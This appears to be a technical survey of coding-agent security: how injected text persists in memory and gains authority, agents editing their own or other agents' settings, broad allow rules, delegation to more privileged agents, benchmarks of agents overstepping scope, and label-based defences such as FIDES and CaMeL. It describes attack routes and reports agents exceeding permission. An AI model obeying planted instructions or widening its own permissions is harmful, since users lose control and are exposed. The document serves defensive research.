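In Codex, the sentence in a package's documentation about regenerating the test data first enters the context as a tool result and lasts for one session. If the agent writes it to the project's memory file, the harness will load it in later sessions as a user message, giving it a higher role and a wider scope. Gemini CLI normally loads both project memory and user-wide memory at the system level. Moving the sentence from project memory to user-wide memory therefore leaves its role unchanged but applies it to projects unrelated to the package.

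Loading stored text in more sessions can do harm even if the text gains no authority. Each session that loads it gives the agent another chance to obey it, just as each turn does within a long session. Some of those sessions may also involve more sensitive files or stronger credentials than the one in which the agent first read the text.

### What twelve harnesses load

Li and colleagues built a tool that searches a harness's source code for context sources, and ran it on 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. A language model does the searching and may report sources that don't exist, so the tool then tests each one. It puts a random marker in the suspected source, starts the agent and looks for the marker in the request the harness sends to the model. The marker's position in the request shows its role.

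Three launches, two in the same project and one in a different folder, establish the marker's scope. The marker has user scope if it appears in the requests from all three launches, project scope if it appears only in the two from the same project, and session scope if it appears only in the first. The model that prepares the test never receives the marker, so it can't fake a match.

The tool reported 463 sources and verified 282. It dropped 161, mostly because nobody could put arbitrary text in them, and couldn't set up a working test for the other 20. The true total is probably a little higher, since the search missed 2 of the 30 sources that the researchers had listed by hand for Codex and 4 of the 42 for Gemini CLI. A memory file in the user's home folder and one in the project count as two sources because their scopes differ.

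Of the 282 sources, 181 applied to one project, 74 to all of a user's projects and 27 to a single session. Most of them (183) entered the context at system level, while 60 entered at user level, 9 as assistant text and 30 as tool output. Stored text therefore usually comes back with more authority than the tool result it may have started as. The increase varies by product. Project memory files have the user role in Codex and Claude Code, but the system role in Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code.

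Only 68 of the sources were memory or instruction files. Another 97 were configuration files, and 79 were skills, tool servers and other third-party components. The remaining 38 were descriptions of the environment that the harness gathers itself, such as file listings and recent version-control messages. Vendors rarely document these descriptions, and the user may not know the people who name the files and write the messages.

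### Loaded and followed

Li and colleagues then paired the verified sources within each harness and kept every pair in which moving text from one source to the other would raise its role or scope. This gave 1,761 candidate paths, of which 940 raised only the role, 640 only the scope, and 181 both.

They tested each path in two rounds. In the first, they placed an instruction in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it into the higher one. In the second, they removed the original so that the agent couldn't read it again, kept whatever the agent had stored, and restarted the agent with an unrelated request, such as summarising the project. The stored instruction asked only for something harmless and easy to see, such as a particular tag in the reply.

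A path counted as loaded if the instruction reached the higher source, and as verified if the agent also followed it. With GPT-5.5, 1,315 paths loaded and 1,034 of those were verified. With GPT-5.4 mini, 1,284 loaded and 1,028 were verified. A model may ignore a loaded instruction that another model, or the same model on another task, would follow. Li and colleagues therefore regard every loaded path as potentially exploitable and report the verified count mainly for reference.

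The loaded figure depends on the model as well as the harness, because the model has to copy the text in the first round. Li and colleagues tested two harnesses with four models each, and their results show the difference this makes.

| Harness | Model | Loaded | Followed | Followed, as a share of loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (51 paths) | GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 49 | 100% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 45 | 38 | 84% |
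| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 31 | 86% |
| Gemini CLI (102 paths) | GPT-5.4 mini | 101 | 73 | 72% |
| Gemini CLI | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 65 | 64% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 65 | 72% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 65 | 79% |

In the same harness, Claude Code, Opus 4.6 let 13 fewer paths load than GPT-5.4 mini. Once the text was in place, Opus still followed it in 31 of 36 cases. Other paths failed for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. Some sources have room for a short marker but not a whole instruction, and others load only if the user has installed a plugin or started the agent with a certain option.

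The number of paths is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses there are. A harness with $n$ sources has up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the count grows much faster than the number of sources. OpenClaw has 41 sources and 468 of the 1,761 paths, while Claude Code has 15 sources and 51 paths. This imbalance hardly affects the success rate, though. GPT-5.5 followed 59% of all paths, or 61% when every harness is given equal weight.

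The starting point matters more, because Li and colleagues put the instruction straight into the lower source, which in many pairs is itself a settings or memory file that an outsider would first have to reach. Someone who controls only a web page therefore could not directly use all 1,034 paths. Li and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they used one simple template and a human attacker could write something more persuasive. That is fair for the routes, but a model that adds a harmless tag to its reply might still refuse to steal a password.

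### Memory that renews itself

An agent's memory doesn't keep everything. Some agents retain only the most recent history and drop the oldest text as new text arrives. Others save notes in a database and load only the ones that best match the current request, so an injected instruction about shopping may lie unused while the agent books flights. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, tested whether an outsider's text could survive both kinds of filtering. They write the update between sessions as

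$$M_{j+1} = F_M(M_j, C_j)$$

where $M_j$ is the memory at the start of session $j$, $C_j$ is the record of that session and $F_M$ is the agent's normal procedure for updating its memory. The attacker can't edit $M_j$. They can only publish a page that the agent may read, which makes the page's text part of $C_j$.

The test agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash and could search the web, read pages and run commands. Each agent first did tasks that led it to the attacker's page, then did 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Against the first kind of memory, the planted text made the agent fetch a new copy every round, before the old one dropped out. Against the database, the attacker worded the text to match many topics.

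With the first kind of memory, the planted text stayed in the context for the whole test, while ordinary injections disappeared once the history filled up. The database accumulated about 240 copies of the text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent loaded the 50 best matches for an unrelated task, about 23 of them came from the attacker.

How often the attack succeeded depended heavily on how the agent wrote its notes. Agents that stored their raw history carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of rounds, compared with about 12% for agents that stored written reflections and between 3% and 15% for those that stored condensed lessons. Yang and colleagues argue that storing reflections or lessons is no defence, because an agent can still turn a malicious action into a permanent rule. They are right that it sets no limit on the attacker, but a fall of that size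 would matter to anyone choosing a memory design. Condensing also drops the source of the information it keeps, a problem Fei and colleagues found in compaction summaries.

The database result took 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the attacker's page, against a database of 3,000 entries. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single exposure can influence later behaviour. They describe this happening to a medical agent and a shopping agent, but give no success rates for either. The attack on recent history needed only three rounds of exposure, but it depended on the agent returning to the attacker's page every time, so blocking that page should end the renewal.

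Yang and colleagues also tried three defences that rely on wording in the prompt, and the attack still succeeded in more than 60% of rounds. One put marks around the web page and told the model never to obey anything between them. But the agent's template placed retrieved memory outside the marks, so text marked as untrusted when the agent read it came back unmarked. The template put the user's task, the web page and the memory into one prompt, so the text seems to have gained scope without moving to a higher role.

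### Agents that change settings

A memory file gives the model instructions, while a settings file determines what the harness allows. Changing the settings can therefore give the agent permission to execute more actions, even if no text in the context has gained a higher role.

GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot could edit a project's settings without approval, and those settings controlled whether it needed approval for anything else. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could exploit this to run commands on the programmer's machine. He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. According to *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, at least one other researcher reported the same flaw and another seems to have found it in parallel.

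MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) is the official entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773. It dates from 12 August 2025 and gives a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. An attacker needs no rights on the machine, but the user has to take some action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment the next day, which lists no exploitation. The entry classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes the result but not the change of permission that made it possible. It also lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, whereas Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate product.

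Microsoft made broader changes to VS Code the following month, described in *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (Microsoft, 2025). The agent now had to ask before editing common system folders, files outside the project and files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings. Microsoft also renamed the setting that approves everything automatically and didn't carry over users' old choices, so anyone who wanted the setting had to turn it on again and saw a warning when they did. According to Microsoft, many users had enabled it without thinking through the consequences, and some had wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically.

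The same VS Code release that made it harder for the agent to change its own permissions also began to load a project's shared instruction file into chat requests by default. This is useful for teams that work with several agents, but it meant that stored text could reach the model more easily.

Protecting an agent's own settings does not protect the settings of other agents on the same machine. Later in September, Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red, described how Copilot could write to Claude Code's configuration and instruction files. The changes take effect when the programmer next opens Claude Code, which can then run the attacker's code or run commands that previously needed the programmer's approval. Claude Code could change Copilot's settings in return. Willison (2025) observed that a fix that works for one agent fails once several share an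 environment.

Copilot acts here as a confused deputy for an outsider who has no right to configure Claude Code. Copilot was allowed to write files in the project so that it could edit code, but Claude Code treats some of those files as settings the user chose. The attack can succeed even when both vendors' approval rules work as designed, because each set of rules covers only one agent. Claude Code may also hold different credentials, so the attacker can gain its identity as well as wider permissions.

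Microsoft did not consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix, although its team might look into further mitigations, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger recommends that agents at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot. VS Code 1.104 has much the same default. That version also stopped VS Code from automatically picking up tool servers that the user had installed in other applications such as Claude Code, which closes one route from those applications into VS Code.

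### Whether protecting configuration files is enough

Other vendors now protect some files too. In its default sandbox, OpenAI's Codex can write to the project folder except for a few read-only paths, including version-control data and a folder for agent files. In most modes, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to protected paths. Its bypass mode skips the approval prompts, and Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments such as containers.

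Such exceptions matter because Li and colleagues found that 10 of their 12 harnesses could change their own configuration once the user had turned approvals off. Claude Code 2.1.88 was one of the two that still showed an approval prompt. Anthropic's current documentation describes a bypass mode that skips prompts even for the folder holding Claude Code's own settings, so either the behaviour has changed or the test covered a different case.

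File protection also has to cover every tool that can write to the file. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's sandbox confined the agent to the project, but the CLI's built-in memory tool could still save text to the user-wide memory outside the project. An instruction from one untrusted project could then affect all the user's other projects, even after the user deleted the untrusted one. A read-only rule enforced by the operating system would cover more ways of writing to the file than a prompt attached to one editing tool, provided the rule also applies to the memory tool.

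Fully protecting configuration files would still cover only 97 of the 282 sources. Some of the others arrive with material the user chose to download, so the agent never has to write anything. Li and colleagues showed that instructions in a proposed code change could weaken an automated review of that change. VS Code's workspace trust feature addresses part of this problem, and GitHub (2026) reports that users can now browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it. But that decision covers the whole folder, and a large project may contain text from hundreds of authors.

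Memory is harder to protect than settings. Vendors can make settings read-only with little loss of function, since agents rarely need to change their own permissions to complete a task, but an agent with read-only memory couldn't save what it learned. Protecting the settings can keep stored text from expanding execution permission, but the text can still gain a higher role or a wider scope. Yang and colleagues propose recording where each memory entry came from and checking any tool call that retrieved memory has influenced. A simpler partial measure would be to let the agent write project memory freely but require it to ask the user before saving anything for all projects.

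### A public list of context sources

Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a context manifest, a list of every source a harness loads, with its role, its scope and the rules for when it is loaded. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check them for known flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the findings, and Li and colleagues are discussing with vendors whether harnesses could load fewer sources.

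In one of their demonstrations, a careful user reads the obvious instruction files in an unfamiliar project before starting the agent, but the harness also loads another from a folder the user had no reason to open. A manifest listing every loading rule would have shown the user where to look. A company could use the same manifest to decide which sources to turn off, or to see that an update had moved a source from user level to system level.

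A manifest might also help attackers, but probably not by much. Most of these harnesses are open source, and in two of them an automated search found over 90% of the sources people had identified by hand. Withholding a manifest mainly disadvantages users who don't have time to run such a search.

Vendors would have to keep the manifest accurate as their products change. An outside group could check it by placing a random marker in each listed source to confirm its role and scope, then searching the code for unlisted sources. But a manifest doesn't record where the text in each source came from. It can show that project memory enters at system level and returns in every session, but not whether the user wrote a particular line there or the agent copied it from a stranger's web page.

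## Permissions that grow during a task

An agent can gain execution permissions without changing its settings files, because users also grant them through approval prompts. Most coding agents ask before taking an action the harness does not already allow, and many offer to remember the answer. A remembered approval is an allow rule that stays in force after the action that prompted it.

### What a stored approval adds

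Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe such a permission system in terms of sets. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the actions that the sandbox permits without asking, and $P$ the active allow rules. Each rule $\pi$ authorises a set of actions, $[\![\pi]\!]$. The actions that need no approval are then

$$\mathcal{A}(P) = \mathcal{S} \cup \bigcup_{\pi \in P} [\![\pi]\!]$$

The harness runs any action in $\mathcal{A}(P)$ and asks the user about every other. If the user stores a new rule $\pi$, the set becomes

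$$\mathcal{A}(P \cup \{\pi\}) = \mathcal{A}(P) \cup [\![\pi]\!]$$

A union never removes anything, so the agent's set of permitted actions can only grow until somebody deletes a rule. The harness checks only whether an action is in that set. It doesn't take into account the task, the user's reason for agreeing or the text that led the agent to propose the action.

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to fix the failing test and upload the fix to a separate branch, a copy of the project that colleagues can review before it joins the main version. The sandbox blocks network access, so the harness prompts the programmer to approve the upload. The prompt includes an option to allow every later command that begins with "git push", the standard upload command. The programmer chooses that option, expecting a few more uploads to the same branch.

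| Action | Needed for the task | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Yes | Runs | Runs |
| Upload the fix to its own branch | Yes | Asks | Runs |
| Upload to the main branch | No | Asks | Runs |
| Overwrite the main branch's history | No | Asks | Runs |
| Upload the code to a different server | No | Asks | Runs |
| Install a new package | No | Asks | Asks |

The task needed only one of the four actions that the rule newly allows. With $T_q$ as the set of actions the request requires, as in Ji and colleagues' definition, the excess is

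$$[\![\pi]\!] \setminus (\mathcal{A}(P) \cup T_q)$$

The excess arises because the rule matches only the start of a command, while the harm depends on the destination and options that follow. A rule that named the server and branch would have avoided the excess here, but the programmer would have seen another prompt for the next branch. The hosting service may still reject some of these uploads, since the rule doesn't change what the agent's account is allowed to do.

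Allow rules are common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually configured one for shell commands, according to an Anthropic figure that Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite. The figure doesn't measure how broad those rules were.

### How agents ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They tried each product in May and June 2026 from a clean installation or a new account. Where the product allowed it, they granted access to an email account or a folder and gave the agent tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

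Four of the five products relied on permission prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted the user for every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve an action in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could open Gmail without prompting the user.

When products didn't ask the user for permission, they usually let a model decide. Codex has a switch for this, which is off by default, but it applies to every tool in the session. The Claude chatbot had no such switch. Even with "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

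In Claude Cowork, permissions were easier to grant than to withdraw. New sessions started without the old grants, but an old session kept its access to a folder, and the user could reopen that session later. The researchers found no way to remove that access within the app, so $P$ could grow but not shrink in such a session.

Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others adjusted their policies to the user's choices during a task but gave the user no way to undo the adjustment. Michael and Roesner object that this treats a single decision as valid in all future circumstances.

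Their account of the five commercial products is based on outward behaviour, because all five are closed. Vendors change such products often, so a permission withdrawal that failed in June may work now. The count of research proposals is less likely to become outdated, since it is based on published designs.

### Whether to reuse approvals

The main argument for allow rules is that people stop reading prompts when there are too many. Without allow rules, a harness interrupts the user for every action outside the sandbox, and nearly all of those actions are harmless. Michael and Roesner cite research on older software in which overwhelmed users granted more permissions than they should have. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites a review by Peiran Wang and colleagues of 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins. Wang's team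 concluded that current mechanisms leave users to choose between approval fatigue and uncontrolled agents.

A simple model shows when a rule makes the user safer. Suppose that a user who sees $N$ prompts notices a harmful one with probability $q(N)$, which falls as $N$ rises. An allow rule removes $r$ of the prompts, but with probability $c$ it also covers the harmful action, which the user then never sees. The rule helps if

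$$(1-c)\,q(N-r) > q(N)$$

In an invented example, a user catches 30% of harmful requests when shown 200 prompts and 80% when shown 20. A rule that removes 180 prompts is then worth having as long as $c$, the share of harmful requests it would allow without a prompt, is below 62.5%. A narrow rule for a command that the agent repeats all day can therefore be worthwhile, because it removes many prompts and covers little else.

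In the model, $c$ is a fixed property of the rule, which is too optimistic if an outsider can affect either the rule or the later action. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that outside text influenced which permissions coding agents requested, although they assumed the user had approved the request when they measured the later harm.

A stored rule also doesn't record why the user granted it. The programmer in the example agreed to "git push" because the fix was going to a branch that colleagues would review. If the rule is still active a month later, it will also allow an upload to the main branch, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction in a stranger's file. A new permission prompt would have given the programmer a chance to notice that the circumstances had changed.

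SEAgent, a defence proposed by Ji and colleagues, records part of the reason for an approval. When one of its rules requires a decision, the user can refuse, allow the action for the current round or always allow the pattern. Choosing "always allow" stores the exact path the information took through the system, including the tools and agents involved, so the approval doesn't cover the same final action when the information comes from somewhere else. However, the exception is permanent and takes priority over broader rules, so a hasty approval can switch off a block that would otherwise have applied.

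The timing of prompts matters too. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points within a task instead of once at the end. This preference doesn't show that they made better decisions, but with an earlier prompt, users can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Reusing a permission is easiest to justify within a single task, where the user's reason for granting it still holds and most of the repeated prompts occur. In the survey of agent security that defines semantic privilege escalation, Chu recommends withdrawing or narrowing permissions once a task is complete. Users would still avoid many of the repeated prompts, but they would have to give new approvals for each task.

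### Authorised calls with an unauthorised result

Even narrow rules don't restrict how allowed actions are combined. $\mathcal{A}(P)$ is a set of single actions, so the harness allows any sequence whose steps are each allowed. The semantic privilege escalation that Chu describes, such as reading a private file and then posting it publicly, therefore triggers no prompt once both calls are allowed.

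The number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of permitted actions. With $m$ actions there are $m^n$ sequences of length $n$, so ten actions allow 1,000 three-step sequences and eleven allow 1,331. By approving the eleventh action, the user makes 331 new sequences possible. Nearly all of them are harmless or pointless, but the user has not seen any of them in a prompt.

One remedy Chu lists is to set conditions that must hold throughout the task, for example, that the agent never emails anyone outside the user's original contacts. SEAgent includes a rule of this kind, which blocks the email tool once information has flowed to it from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Such a rule catches the combined effect of reading the data and sending email, but it also stops a user from emailing a medical record to a doctor.

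The designer of a check on sequences must also choose how far back it looks. Ji and colleagues found that if the system keeps a record of every earlier flow of information, a web search in one round can make an unrelated request for a photograph in the next look like an attack. They also found that if the system deletes those records but the text stays in the agent's memory, an instruction from the search can take effect later without any visible link to its source. SEAgent therefore clears both the records and the agent's memory after each round. If the next request needs earlier material, SEAgent restores it along with its recorded links.

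### Requests passed to an agent with wider rights

Delegation can move text into a more privileged role, and it can also pass a request to an agent with permissions the sender lacks. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this with a household system where one agent controls the door locks. The user installs a web-search agent from an outside developer, who has hidden an instruction in its system prompt. The search agent has no tool for the locks, but when the user asks for a search, it messages the other agents asking them to open the door, and the lock agent complies.

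The researchers got the same result with a trustworthy search agent that had read an injected instruction. They first used a system that broadcasts every message to all agents, then reproduced the attack in one where agents write to each other directly, so the attack does not depend on broadcasting. They showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

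Neither agent's own permissions changed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rights of the search agent and the lock agent, anyone who controls the first can reach

$$R_1 \cup R_2$$

as long as the second does what the first asks. A user who reviews each agent's permissions separately would see a search tool with no access to the door.

Android had the same confused-deputy problem before language models did. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, found 15 vulnerabilities of this kind in five of the core system applications. Their remedy, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged one. In the household example, a rule of this kind could limit the lock agent to

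$$R_1 \cap R_2$$

while it handles the search agent's message. The intersection does not include opening the door, so the request would fail however persuasive it was.

The same rule would disable many useful agent systems. Designers often give the main agent few tools of its own and have it plan the work and assign each part to a specialist. If the specialists could use only the rights they share with the main agent, they would have almost none. The relevant rights are those of the user who set the task, and the lock agent can't infer them from the message alone. Hardy's capabilities address this by requiring the sender to pass along a right it holds. For example, a user could give the main agent, but not the search agent, a right to open the door for one delivery.

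Checking only the immediate sender is not enough. In *Security testing of second order permission re-delegation vulnerabilities in android apps*, Demissie and Ceccato describe a malicious app that uses a defective privileged app as a proxy to forward its requests to the system. The system then receives each request from an app that is entitled to make it. An agent system has the same weakness if a search agent writes to a planner and the planner writes to a lock agent. Any limit on the request's rights has to stay with it through every step.

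### How often agents exceed their scope

Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably did only what the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* tests whether they do, using 500 scenarios with harmless requests in 24 categories. Each scenario contains traps, which are actions beyond the request that a program can detect afterwards, such as deleting a file the user never mentioned. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted overeager one. They then ran four harnesses with up to five models each, for about 7,500 runs, and counted a run as overeager if it triggered any trap.

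They also disabled the permission checks, so in effect $\mathcal{A}(P)$ contained every action the agent could attempt. The rates therefore estimate what agents do without permission checks, and each broad allow rule a user adds brings an agent closer to that condition. The table gives the rates for the three models the researchers ran in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
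|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Agents overstepped in an average of 10.8% of runs across all 15 combinations. The same Sonnet model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the harness made a large difference. The researchers attribute this to OpenHands asking before it continues. That is plausible, but the harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of asking. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, the highest share of the four harnesses, so overstepping less did not obviously reduce task completion.

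A lower overrun rate did not always mean fewer serious overruns. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI had a lower overall overrun rate (16.9%) than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but it triggered 55 traps of the highest severity, compared with 14 for Sonnet 4.6.

The automatic scoring somewhat overstates the rates. When people rechecked 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 the program had flagged and found none it had missed. All six errors were in one category, which covers files that change between a check and an action. Leaving that category out would lower Claude Code's rate in a repeat run of the benchmark from 12.4% to about 10.5%.

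In the benchmark's best-known result, from a separate set of 76 scenarios, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate with GLM-4.6 from zero to 17.1%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, interprets this as a sign that the agent relies on matching a statement of scope instead of inferring the limits from the task. But in the main benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. With the paragraph removed, MiniMax-M2.7 had rates of 6.6% and 21.1% on two versions of the smaller test generated from different random seeds. Stating the limits probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

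The survey, dated July 2026, lists only this paper on the subject. Another benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in everyday work.

Agents may also overstep because the task leaves them no other way to succeed. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) includes 30 security-testing tasks whose goal an agent can reach only by leaving the systems it has permission to test, so the correct response is to stop short of the goal. A second version of each task removes the limits to measure whether the agent can reach the goal at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points higher on keeping within the limits, but two models and 30 tasks are too few to establish a trend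 between ability and overstepping. An agent can also break the limits and still fail to reach the goal, so the scores for keeping within the limits depend partly on another model's judgement.

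## Tracking the origin of text through the loop

Once the programmer stores an allow rule for uploads, the harness runs an upload suggested by a stranger's file just as it runs one the programmer wanted. The harness could treat these cases differently if it recorded where each piece of text came from, kept that record as the agent rewrote the text, and checked it before every action. This approach, called information-flow control, is much older than language models.

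### The combination rule

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives every piece of data a security label and orders the labels, so that a system can work out the label of data made from several inputs. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model uses levels to protect integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted, by keeping less trusted data from flowing into more trusted data.

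Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to agents. The simplest version has two integrity labels, trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) and untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). If $z$ is made from $x$ and $y$, its label is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

where $\sqcup$ selects the more restrictive label.

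Suppose the programmer asks the agent to summarise a package's documentation. The request is trusted and the documentation page is untrusted, so the summary's label is $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$. The summary is untrusted even if the model uses its own words and the page contains no attack, because the label records who could have influenced the text. More detailed labels list the possible writers and are combined by union, so this summary's label would name both the programmer and the package's maintainer. Confidentiality labels list the permitted readers and are combined by intersection, since only someone allowed to read every source should read the result.

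Unlike a message role, an integrity label under the combination rule can become more trusted only if someone deliberately raises it. A harness that assigned roles according to these labels would therefore prevent the kind of rise that He and colleagues define as escalation.

### Labels in the agent loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary loop as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software around it labels the result, either as a whole or field by field.
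2. The harness gives the context the combined label of all the messages in it.
3. The model's next output receives the context's label, because nobody can tell precisely which messages shaped it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels of the call and its arguments. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted label.
5. The result's label combines those of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

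The policy engine is ordinary software, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. But one untrusted web page makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy engine then blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session. CaMeL and FIDES, two defences from 2025, reduce this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

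Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which builds on a two-model pattern that Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans the task without reading outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with an agent that must find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

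The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address and sends the message. CaMeL's interpreter runs this program and keeps the channel's text in a variable that the privileged model never receives. The quarantined model returns an address in a fixed format, and the interpreter tags it with its sources and permitted readers. Before making the call that sends the message, the interpreter runs a policy function that can allow or block the call based on those tags.

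An instruction planted in the channel can't add a payment, because the program doesn't include one. It could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues would keep a message from going to that address, because it refuses any direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But it would also block this task when the address was correct.

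Untrusted data can also affect which branch of the program runs. If the program sends one message when a meeting is confirmed and another when it isn't, a false confirmation makes it send the wrong one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't introduce actions the plan did not contain. One of the paper's co-authors also worked on CaMeL.

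### How FIDES carries labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one action at a time, as in an ordinary loop. It hides a tool result from the model only if showing the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The model then sees a variable name instead of the text and can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

Some tasks require the main model to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, which makes the context untrusted, or ask a quarantined model a question and limit the form of the answer. For example, a user may want the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no. A policy can accept that answer despite its untrusted source because a single bit can't carry an instruction. If the answer is yes,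 the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading. An attacker could create a false meeting this way but couldn't make the agent delete the calendar.

Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of their main evaluation because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them. Their results therefore don't show how well this feature works in practice.

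### Security and completed tasks

The evaluation used AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The injection counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
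|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES without checks still allowed 21 injections, because the model could open untrusted variables. Adding the checks stopped these. A simpler agent without checks, which hid untrusted text and could not open it, also allowed no injections, but it completed fewer tasks than unchecked FIDES in all four environments. The zeros partly reflect how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels could not miss an attack. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a real company would label its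 data correctly. The review also excluded some messages that the policies permitted and some attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions.

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. The completion rate for FIDES was still about 8 percentage points higher than for the ordinary agent with the same checks, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

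Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to label-based defences. An undefended agent gets credit for every task it completes, although in practice a user would have to approve its consequential actions. They therefore measured the share of tasks an agent could complete without any approvals. With the o3-mini model, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, the same agent with label checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that it could avoid plans the policy engine would refuse.

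With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when approvals were available (73.2% against 75.7%), but needed about half as many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve every legitimate action and stop every harmful one. If users pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, this assumption probably understates the benefit of asking less often.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

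| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
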